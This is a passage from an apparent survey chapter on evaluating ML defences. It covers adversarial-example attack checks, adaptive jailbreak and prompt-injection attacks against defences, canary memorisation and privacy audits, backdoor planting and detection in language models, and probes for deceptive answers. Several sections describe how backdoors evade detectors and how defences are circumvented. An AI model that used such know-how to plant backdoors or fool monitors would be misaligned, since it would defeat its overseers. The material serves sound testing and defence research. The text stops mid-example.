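The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy at a limit of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at about half that limit. Anyone choosing by published accuracy would have preferred thermometer encoding, which reported 80%, to the model that actually kept 47%.

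Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than an attack that takes many.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
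- Raising the limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

These checks work like metamorphic relations, with the attack as the program under test. Nobody knows the model's true accuracy under attack, but a stronger attack should not do worse than a weaker one. The paper on thermometer encoding already reported results that broke this rule. Adversarial examples made for another model lowered the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full knowledge of the defence left it at 80%.

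### Checking the attack while it runs

Pintor and colleagues developed six indicators that a program can calculate automatically, each with a suggested remedy.

| What the indicator detects | How it detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation gives an error | Approximate the operation responsible |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random changes |
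| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that wasn't one | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving at the end | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when it may change the image freely | Change the loss function |

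Silent success is a programming error that makes a test fail to report an attack that worked. PGD can find an adversarial example and then step past it, and the versions in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last image even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

The indicator for incomplete optimisation divides the improvement in the best loss over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole run. If the best loss fell from 2.0 to 0.5 over the whole run, and from 0.56 to 0.5 in the last ten steps, the result is 0.06 ÷ 1.5, or 4%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the attack needs more time.

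For the last indicator, the correct result is known in advance. An attacker who may change an image without limit could replace it with a picture of something else, so an adversarial example must exist, and a program that can't find one is faulty.

Testers calculate the first two indicators on a few images before the main attack, since a problem detected by either would make the full run useless. They check the next three after the run and repeat the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails, they check the last indicator.

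Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, using 100 images for each. The table gives the share of images that the model still classified correctly under attack. They ran AutoPGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, with two loss functions.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original attack | AutoPGD, loss 1 | AutoPGD, loss 2 | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
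| Defensive distillation | Gradient unavailable | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy gradient | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Noisy gradient | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial example detector | Stopped too early | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
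| Deep neural rejection | Stopped too early | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Running a good automatic attack isn't enough to test a defence. A model defended with defensive distillation kept 99% accuracy against one version of AutoPGD and 0% against the other. On three other defences, both versions left much more accuracy than the corrected attack did. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) adds that researchers have usually compared new attacks under different conditions, so published rankings don't reliably show which attack to choose.

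The researchers already knew that most of the seven original evaluations were wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators recognise known mistakes. They also checked an undefended model and an adversarially trained one, and no indicator triggered on either. They then attacked six more published models with AutoPGD. For each model, the attack failed on at least two of the ten images they tried, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They called these evaluations unreliable, which fairly describes the attack, but the models' true accuracy could be much lower than reported or about the same.

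### Giving the attack something to find

The indicators look for known problems, and an attack can trigger none of them and still be too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a more direct check. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, which makes it a planted fault, and then run the attack. The test works as follows for each image:

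1. The tester makes many slightly changed copies of the image. Most are well inside the permitted limit, and at least one is exactly at the limit.
2. The tester passes the copies through the defended network, keeping every layer except the last.
3. The tester trains a new last layer to give one label to the original and the inner copies, and another label to the copies at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, the tester skips the image.
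4. The tester runs the original attack on the altered model. The copies at the limit are adversarial examples, so a good attack should find one of them or another like them.
5. The tester also tries about as many random changes as the attack made queries, to measure how easy the search is.

In the two-pixel example, every copy within 0.02 of the original rounds to a = 0.50, b = 0.50, and the copy at a = 0.47, b = 0.53 rounds to a = 0.45, b = 0.55. A new last layer can easily separate these two rounded points. The ordinary attack still fails the test because its gradient is zero, while the attack that ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient passes.

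To pass Zimmermann and colleagues' test, an attack had to succeed on at least 95% of images. They applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it for 11. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. The remaining two had appeared sound, but Zimmermann and colleagues looked for mistakes because of the low scores.

For one of them, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images. Its code had let some of the model's internal settings change during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but the original attack did not target the detector. An attack that targeted both the model and the detector reduced the accuracy from 99% to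 below 12%.

Detectors need a second version of the test, because an attack that ignores the detector might pass the first by luck. In this version, the attack has to find examples that the detector *does* flag. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

The test wrongly passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the model had predicted, even when that label was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The altered model always labels the original image correctly, so the test couldn't reveal this error. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so passing the test was little evidence that the attack was strong. For four defences, by contrast, an improved attack broke the defence but still failed the test, which suggests that an even stronger attack exists.

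### Why language models are harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models. An image attack has a clear goal, a limit on the size of the change and a gradient to follow. A *jailbreak*, a request worded so that a model does something its developers trained it to refuse, has none of these in a comparable form.

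No formula measures whether an answer is harmful, so attack programs use a substitute, such as the probability that the answer begins by agreeing to help. Text consists of separate tokens, so the attacker can't make a tiny change in the direction of the gradient. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as extremely inefficient and close to random. People, rather than programs, still find the strongest attacks, often with methods that are hard to turn into an optimisation problem, such as role-play or long conversations.

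This also rules out some of the checks described above. Most of Pintor and colleagues' indicators measure the progress of a gradient-based search, so they can't measure whether a person tried hard enough. The check that removes the limit on an attack has no clear equivalent either, because researchers almost never limit the wording of a request. If nobody can make a language model produce a harmful answer, researchers can't assume that a request that would do so exists.

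Defences can also make a judge model's scores misleading. If a developer adds a filter that resembles the judge, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, so the defence can score nearly perfectly even though harmful answers get through. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may not be able to repeat the test on the same system.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view. One is that the research looks harder because it now deals with real security instead of toy problems. Another is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. The researchers accept that this may be true of typical attacks but say resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved.

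### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many developers test their defences with a *static* attack set, a fixed list of texts that worked against earlier models. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and revises the attack based on how the model responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

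The researchers attacked the defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposed changes, and human attackers. Two defences that use extra instructions to keep the model on the user's task let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks, but the search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with the search. The search succeeded somewhat less often, 71% of the time, against PIGuard, which is a separate detector.

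Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that they didn't just exploit scoring errors. The tests differed between defences, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, while the automatic search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined efforts of many people with one program, but it shows that people can find attacks where an automatic search fails.

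Later studies found the same gap. *AutoDojo* reports that static attacks on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so every defence added to that model seemed almost perfect. Its adaptive attacks worked against most defences that had stopped the static ones, but they did worse than the static attacks against some weak defences. This suggests, by the reasoning of Athalye and colleagues, that the adaptive search could have been stronger.

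*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that did very well on static tests. It ran the static tests on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so part of the gap may come from that choice.

An adaptive attack can fail for the same reason as the attack on the rounded image. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, tried an attack program that learns from a reward. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at exactly zero, so the program couldn't tell a promising attempt from a useless one. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to static attacks.

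Defences outside the model may be more reliable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements against an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test for defences that check an agent's actions. The attacker in this test knows the defence's rules. According to the paper, nobody yet knows whether such defences would withstand a strong attack of this kind.

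### Does raising the attacker's cost count?

A defence can be useful even if a determined attacker can break it. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. Real attackers may also lack the advantages that researchers give themselves. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see the gradients of a network intrusion detector and usually can't query it. It also cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector.

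Athalye and colleagues reject computing time as a measure of robustness. They say a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguish a few days of computing from the effort needed to break good encryption, which is beyond any current technology. But they gave their attackers large computing resources and said that they were not studying how hard each defence was to break. Their success rates therefore show that the defences can fail, but are little help in estimating the resources a criminal would need.

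How much a defence hinders an attacker by requiring more attempts depends on what each attempt costs and whether anyone notices the failures. Suppose a defence lowers the success rate of each independent attempt from 50% to 1%. The attacker then needs 100 attempts on average instead of two. If an attempt costs a cent and nobody notices failures, the defence offers little protection. If failed attempts alert the security team, the team may stop the attacker before one succeeds.

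Combining defences might make attacks even harder. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that several detection methods that work differently are harder to evade than a stronger version of one method. This depends on the methods failing independently, but the safety judges discussed earlier often made the same mistakes. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors.

The effort needed to break a defence can also fall over time. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had a language model agent try to break published defences against adversarial examples. It broke 13% of them, and an agent with a stronger model broke 21%. These figures date from March 2025, so they may understate what newer models can do. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that models resisted fewer prompt injection attacks when the attacking model was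 stronger.

A developer can reasonably claim that a defence makes attacks harder to carry out, but should state how many attempts or how much computing the best known attack needed, and which model carried it out. Hidden gradients rarely support such a claim, because much of the extra effort goes into writing a better attack program, and once somebody publishes it, other attackers can use it with almost no effort.

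## Planting known faults to check the tests

Zimmermann and colleagues checked an attack by giving it something to find. Software testers use the same idea, called *mutation testing*, to check a whole set of tests. A tool makes many mutants of a program, each with one small fault, as PIE does to estimate infection. Here, though, the tester runs all the tests on every mutant. A test that passes on the original and fails on a mutant has *killed* that mutant. The score is

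mutation score = mutants killed ÷ mutants that behave differently from the original

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, and the score leaves them out because no test could kill them.

Suppose the server correctly rejects names longer than 64 characters, and a mutant changes that limit to 65. Tests that send only ten-character names run the length check, so a coverage tool counts the check as tested, but the mutant survives. A test with a 65-character name kills it, provided the oracle checks that the server refused the name. A surviving mutant can therefore reveal a weak oracle as well as a missing input.

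*Mutation Analysis* (2022) applies this method to fuzzers and calls a mutant "immortal" if no crash oracle can detect it. A mutant that lets every user open every document would usually be immortal, since opening a document doesn't cause a crash.

Real faults are often more complicated than a changed number. Testers justify using mutants by the *coupling effect*, the claim that tests which detect simple faults will very probably detect complex ones too.

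A tester can plant a fault in a learned model's training program, training data or finished weights. The tester can also plant a record that the model should not memorise, or a backdoor that a scanner should find.

### Inserted records and exposure

A language model can memorise a rare string from its training data, such as a credit card number, and later reveal it to a stranger. Testers can't easily search for secrets they don't know about. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) therefore added random strings, which they call *canaries*, to the training data and measured how well the model memorised them.

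In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on 5 megabytes of financial news and a single sentence containing a social security number. When they typed "My social security number is 078-", the model supplied the remaining digits, even though its weights, about 600,000 of them, were too few to store the whole data set.

Waiting for a model to write the secret is a weak test, though, because it can miss a secret the model has memorised. Another canary was "The random number is 281265017". After the words "The random number is", the model gave the highest probability to the digit 0, so a program that always picked the most probable digit would have started with the wrong one. But when the researchers ranked all nine-digit numbers by the model's probabilities, the canary came first, which showed that the model had memorised it.

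They turned the rank into a measure called *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(number of possible records) − log₂(rank)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂(1,000,000,000) is about 29.9. A canary ranked first has the maximum exposure, about 29.9 bits, because log₂(1) is zero. At rank 1,000, its exposure would be about 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who tries the numbers in the model's order.

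A canary that the model has not memorised can land anywhere in the ranking. Its exposure will be above 1 about half the time, so a value of 1 or 2 is little evidence of memorisation. A value of 10 or more would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible records, so testers can't directly compare exposures for canaries of different formats.

Ranking every possibility takes a lot of computation for nine digits and is impossible for long strings, so Carlini and colleagues estimate the canary's rank from a random sample of alternatives. If the canary is more probable than everything in the sample, they fit a curve to the sampled probabilities and extrapolate.

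Carlini and colleagues used the method on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on millions of users' emails. They inserted canaries of five or seven random words, each between 1 and 10,000 times, and trained the model on a billion sequences. The rarest canaries left no sign of memorisation. Even with 10,000 copies, the exposure was only about 10, far too low to extract the canary. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences completely memorised a canary that occurred four times.

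A model's accuracy does not reliably indicate this kind of leak. The researchers trained two models to almost the same accuracy with different settings, and one memorised canaries much more strongly than the other. Memorisation also began early in training, so stopping early did not prevent it. Canaries unlike anything else in the data give a result that approximates the worst case, while canaries that resemble ordinary text give one closer to the average.

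*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the exposure formula to language models during fine-tuning. It plants secret codes, called canaries, in the training samples and compares the probability the model assigns to the true code with the probabilities it assigns to other codes. This can reveal slight memorisation even if the model never writes the code. The paper also compares the model with one fine-tuned without canaries, to check whether they affected performance on the real task.

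### Auditing a privacy guarantee

In *The Secret Sharer*, only *differential privacy* eliminated memorisation completely, and it made the models somewhat less useful. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. The limit has two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). For any possible outcome, and any two data sets that differ in one record,

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

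A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0 the record makes almost no difference, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Developers prove that their method satisfies this limit. A tester can check the claim by planting a record. The tester trains many models with the record and many without it, and then guesses from each finished model whether the record was there. The true positive rate is the share of models trained with the record for which the tester guesses "present", and the false positive rate is the same share for models trained without it. Since guessing "present" is itself a possible outcome, the limit applies to it:

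true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Rearranging gives the smallest ε that is compatible with the test:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate)

With a true positive rate of 0.10, a false positive rate of 0.001 and δ near zero, the lower bound on ε is ln(100), or about 4.6. A developer who claimed ε = 1 would be wrong, because that limit allows a ratio of at most about 2.7 between the two rates, and the tester found 100.

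The tester also needs confidence intervals, because the rates are only estimates. If a tester makes one lucky correct guess of "present" and never guesses it wrongly, the measured false positive rate is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε. Auditors avoid this by using the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. If the rates of 0.10 and 0.001 came from 1,000 models of each kind, the 95% intervals would give a true positive rate of at least 0.082 and a false positive rate of at most 0.0056, and the bound on ε would fall from 4.6 to about 2.7.

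Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a published method called Backpropagation Clipping. It limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise to hide what remains. Its developers reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, a guarantee about 30 times better than the previous best. The audit proceeded as follows:

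1. The researchers took an image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and added a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They had tried 25 images and kept the one that was easiest to detect.
2. They trained 100,000 models on the normal data and 100,000 on the same data with this image added.
3. They guessed "present" whenever a model's loss on the image was below 2.64. They had chosen this threshold on separate models, which they then discarded so that the choice could not bias the result.

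The researchers guessed "present" for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and for 174 of the others, a ratio of 28. The claimed guarantee allows a ratio of about 1.23. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. They note that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

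The fault was in the code, which made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). The method's developers accepted the finding and began to correct the code. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the fault, because less noise makes a model more accurate. The suspiciously good score was a result of the fault. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other implementations with very similar errors, and they suggest a simple check that the gradient for a batch never exceeds the largest size the proof permits, which is the kind of invariant TrainCheck looks for.

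An audit can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one, for the same reason that a failed attack doesn't prove a model secure.

Training thousands of large language models for a test isn't feasible. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) avoids this by planting many records at once. The tester flips a coin for each record to decide whether to include it, trains a single model and guesses which records it was trained on. If δ is near zero, the probability that each guess is right is at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. A tester who got 90 out of 100 guesses right could conclude with 95% confidence that ε was at least about 1.5.

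Neither kind of audit locates the fault. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) points out that modern private algorithms chain together many components, and that tests of inputs and outputs alone can't identify which component broke the privacy guarantee. It proposes a "gray-box" audit of differential privacy libraries to find where and why an implementation fails.

### What TrojAI found

Researchers have studied backdoors on a larger scale than any other planted fault. From 2020, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop backdoor detectors. Its evaluators trained large collections of models, some clean and some with known backdoors, which they called trojans. Research teams submitted detectors, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen.

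*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) identifies two approaches to detecting backdoors. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best when the model under test is small and the tester has reference models to compare it against, but it is much less effective on large models. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

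Reese and colleagues are much less optimistic about today's language models, which they call an unsolved security challenge. They describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for these models. The programme did not test models with more than about seven billion weights. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models in each round, and many were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. Even when a tester has found a backdoor, removing it without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem.

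Some clean models had learned false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behaved like planted triggers. The report calls these "natural trojans". They often caused false alarms, although an attacker might be able to exploit them like a real backdoor.

### Recovering a trigger from a language model

A tester can look for a backdoor in an image classifier by searching for a trigger for each label in turn. A language model doesn't have a short list of outputs to search this way. Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so a tester who doesn't know what the backdoor does has no clear target for the search.

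Even a tester who knows the unwanted behaviour may find the wrong trigger. In *ToxScreen* (2026), three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which made the model misbehave for a different reason. Ranking candidate strings by how often each produced the behaviour did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the trigger has to be among the candidates, and getting it there is difficult.

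Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, introduced, builds its list from the model's own memory. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat format. Backdoored models often respond with fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
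2. It picks out suspicious strings from these fragments.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and often makes the output much less random.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which makes the trigger easier to find. But Souly and colleagues found that a phrase resembling their trigger did not activate the backdoor, so whether an inexact trigger works probably depends on how the attacker trained the model.

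*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, in tests on models with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner also recovered a working trigger in most of six models whose backdoor produced insecure code, which varies more than a fixed output. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. If one published model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 11 false alarms for each backdoor found.

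The scanner also depends on the model repeating its training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in a fictional franchise instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper did not test the complete scanner, but the result suggests that a trigger topic is much harder to recover than a trigger phrase.

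Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of the trusted original from those of the fine-tuned model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens, so the method repeats the measurement on a few clean models and looks for a token that scores unusually high in the suspect. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and a version of it flagged none of six clean models. However, the main tests used models with only about 360 million weights and an artificial task.

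Some poisoned models have no trigger to recover. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models that insert an attacker's chosen content whenever they perform a particular task, such as writing verse. They ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 of these models. The scanner correctly found no trigger, but a tester might have concluded from this that the models were safe.

The researchers' own method compares the new model with its original version on 141 tasks and selects the three on which they differ most. It then looks for words that keep appearing in the new model's answers but never in the original's. In one run, it flagged 56 of 108 poisoned models and named the right task for 55 of them, with one false alarm on 30 clean models. Only about half of the attacks had worked well, so 56 is a better result than it seems. But the tester has to include the right task in the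 list. When the researchers removed it, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

These detection rates apply to faults that researchers chose and planted. Natural faults, or those planted by a real attacker, may be harder to find.

In ordinary software, the evidence mostly supports using planted faults, called mutants, in place of real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reviews earlier comparisons. One found that mutants and real faults caused quite similar errors and failures. Another found that carefully selected mutants give a good indication of how well a set of tests detects real faults. But a later study of methods for deciding which tests to run first concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*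 (2026) warns that the usual mutants may include too many simple arithmetic and logical errors and too few faults in algorithms and data structures.

Less is known about learned models. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) found no earlier systematic study of whether mutants in deep learning resemble real faults. Real faults are hard to collect for comparison, and one group of researchers could reproduce only 52% of those in published collections.

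The TrojAI results give the objection more support. For one round on language models, the evaluators accepted a poisoned model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. They later tried the four best detectors on 12 rejected models with weaker backdoors. All four had perfect scores on the official test, but the worst did little better than guessing on these models. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may be satisfied with a weak backdoor, so the official test had left out a realistic threat. In an earlier round, however, on models that answer questions, switching to weaker backdoors typically lowered the detectors' scores by less than 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

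Test results also depend on how evaluators plant the backdoor. Reese and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect an active backdoor from a model's activations. When the unwanted text always came immediately after the trigger in training, the classifiers scored 0.998 on average on the same scale. When it appeared at a random point later in the text, they scored 0.865. Evaluators who used only the first arrangement would have overestimated how well the classifiers detect backdoors.

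Sun and colleagues found a similar effect when they made the training data more varied. With 20 harmless tasks in the data, their method identified the poisoned task in 8 of 12 models. With 100 harmless tasks, it identified the poisoned task in only 1 model, although 8 of the attacks still worked well. The extra tasks had changed the model in many other places, so the poisoned task no longer stood out. When they checked the ten most changed tasks instead of three, the method again identified the poisoned task in 8 models, but the longer list caused more mistakes with the smaller data set.

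Some evidence also suggests that planted behaviours are not entirely artificial. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 24 billion weights and a backdoor that made them switch languages. They compared the ten attention heads (the parts of the network that pass information between tokens) that responded most to the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the model's ordinary choice of language. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model, so the backdoor had largely reused parts that the model already had. These models switch languages anyway, so a stranger behaviour might rely less on existing parts.

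TrojAI offers another reason to plant faults. Detectors built to find deliberate backdoors also found natural trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody had planted. The scoring counted these as false alarms, but a security tester would want to know about them.

A real attacker may also know which test the defender will use. Khilar tested this by training models to keep the detector's score low while learning the backdoor. The detector then missed the trigger in all eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Sun and colleagues instead disguised the planted content with several alternative wordings, which made the attack less effective in all 12 models. Only two attacks still worked well, and the detector caught both. But in an earlier experiment with a simpler disguise, it missed one of the two attacks that still worked. Their attacker did not know the detector's final rules,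 so a better-informed one might do more damage.

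## What testers can learn from inside a model

Khilar's detector needs the weights of both the suspect model and the original, and Microsoft's scanner measures how a model's attention is distributed. Outsiders who can only send text to a model and read its answers can't run either. A tester's *access level*, meaning what the tester may see and change, determines which tests are possible.

The table below is based on a list in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and includes some examples from earlier sections.

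| What the tester has | Tests this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text outputs | Fixed test sets, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on another model, searches that learn from each answer |
| Output probabilities | Searches guided by how close the model came to a particular answer, measuring the exposure of a planted record |
| Gradients | Attacks such as PGD that calculate which change to the input would help most |
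| Activations | Probes and other tools that read internal states, attacks that change those states directly |
| Weights and fine-tuning | Comparing a model with an earlier version, training it a little further to look for suppressed abilities |
| Training data and documentation | Searching for poisoned documents, reviewing how the developers tested the model, aiming new tests at what they left out |

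Security testers call the first row *black-box access* and the first five rows together *white-box access*. *Grey-box access* is anything in between, such as seeing answers with their probabilities. Casper and colleagues call the last row *outside-the-box access*. It doesn't necessarily include the access in the rows above, since a tester could read all the training data and still be unable to run the model.

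### The case for more than black-box access

Casper and colleagues are concerned with audits, in which outsiders examine a company's model for risks. When they wrote, outside audits of the leading commercial models had relied mainly on black-box access. Their argument against this has five premises:

1. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss failures that typical inputs don't trigger, such as backdoors.
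2. Internal access makes the search for failures more efficient and allows kinds of attack that black-box testers can't run.
3. A model can have harmful abilities that its answers don't show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a few examples can bring the abilities back.
4. Some risks come from how a company built its model, and the training data and internal records can reveal them.
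5. Companies can grant this access safely, for example through a remote interface that runs the auditors' tests without letting them copy the weights. They could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level they already accept from their own employees.

They conclude that auditors need more access when the public needs a more thorough audit, and that every audit should state what access the auditors had.

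Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. The difference in efficiency is easy to check for a 28-by-28-pixel image. An attack program with access only to the model's scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and recording how the score changes. This takes 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. A program with internal access gets all 784 values of the gradient from a single calculation.

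The advantage is less clear for language models, because text can't change by tiny amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that people write or guide some of the most effective ones. But they argue that white-box attacks find different failures, such as gibberish strings that make a model comply and that no person would think to try.

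A tester with white-box access can also attack the activations instead of the text. Activations are numbers, so the attack program can change them gradually in the direction of the gradient, which it can't do with text. If no change up to a certain size makes the model fail, neither will any text that shifts the activations by less than that amount. But a change that does make the model fail may not correspond to any possible text, so the attack can raise false alarms. As with any other attack, a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful change exists.

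How much a fine-tuning test matters depends on what access an attacker would have. If anyone can download the weights, or the company lets customers fine-tune the model, an attacker can do what the tester did. If neither is true, the result matters mainly if the weights leak or a jailbreak can bring out the same ability. The tester has to use few enough examples that the model can't have learned the ability from them.

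*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to black-box access. It argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, and that black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than tests with stronger access, and give results guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. A tool that reads activations lacks this guarantee because it measures something no user receives. However, the guarantee holds only if auditors query the same system that users reach, and the three Claude faults showed that one service can treat identical requests differently.

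Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their paper surveys what each technique can do and doesn't measure how many more faults auditors find with more access.

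### How a linear probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that tries to read a property of the input or the model's answer from the activations. The simplest and most common kind is linear. A tester who wants to detect deceptive answers could build one as follows:

1. The tester collects deceptive and honest answers and labels them.
2. The tester runs the model on each example and records the activations of one layer, often at the last token.
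3. A program chooses a weight for each activation and a constant, so that the weighted sum is above zero for deceptive examples and below zero for honest ones.
4. The tester checks the probe on labelled examples that the program hasn't used.
5. If the probe is accurate enough, the tester calculates the same sum for new answers and flags those above zero.

The calculation is

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

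where a₁ to aₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights and b is the constant. The probe needs very little computation once the model has run. The difficult part is getting reliable labels, especially for a property like deception, where the tester has to know what the model took to be true. The tester also has to fit the probe again whenever the developer retrains the model, because the same activation may then mean something else.

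A probe can be perfect on its training examples and fail elsewhere. Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 1 when an answer is deceptive and 0 when it's honest. The second is 2 when the answer is about money and 0 otherwise. All the tester's deceptive examples happen to be about money, and none of the honest ones are. The deceptive examples therefore have the activations (1, 2) and the honest ones (0, 0). The linear probe that separates the two groups by the widest margin is

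score = a₁ + 2a₂ − 2.5

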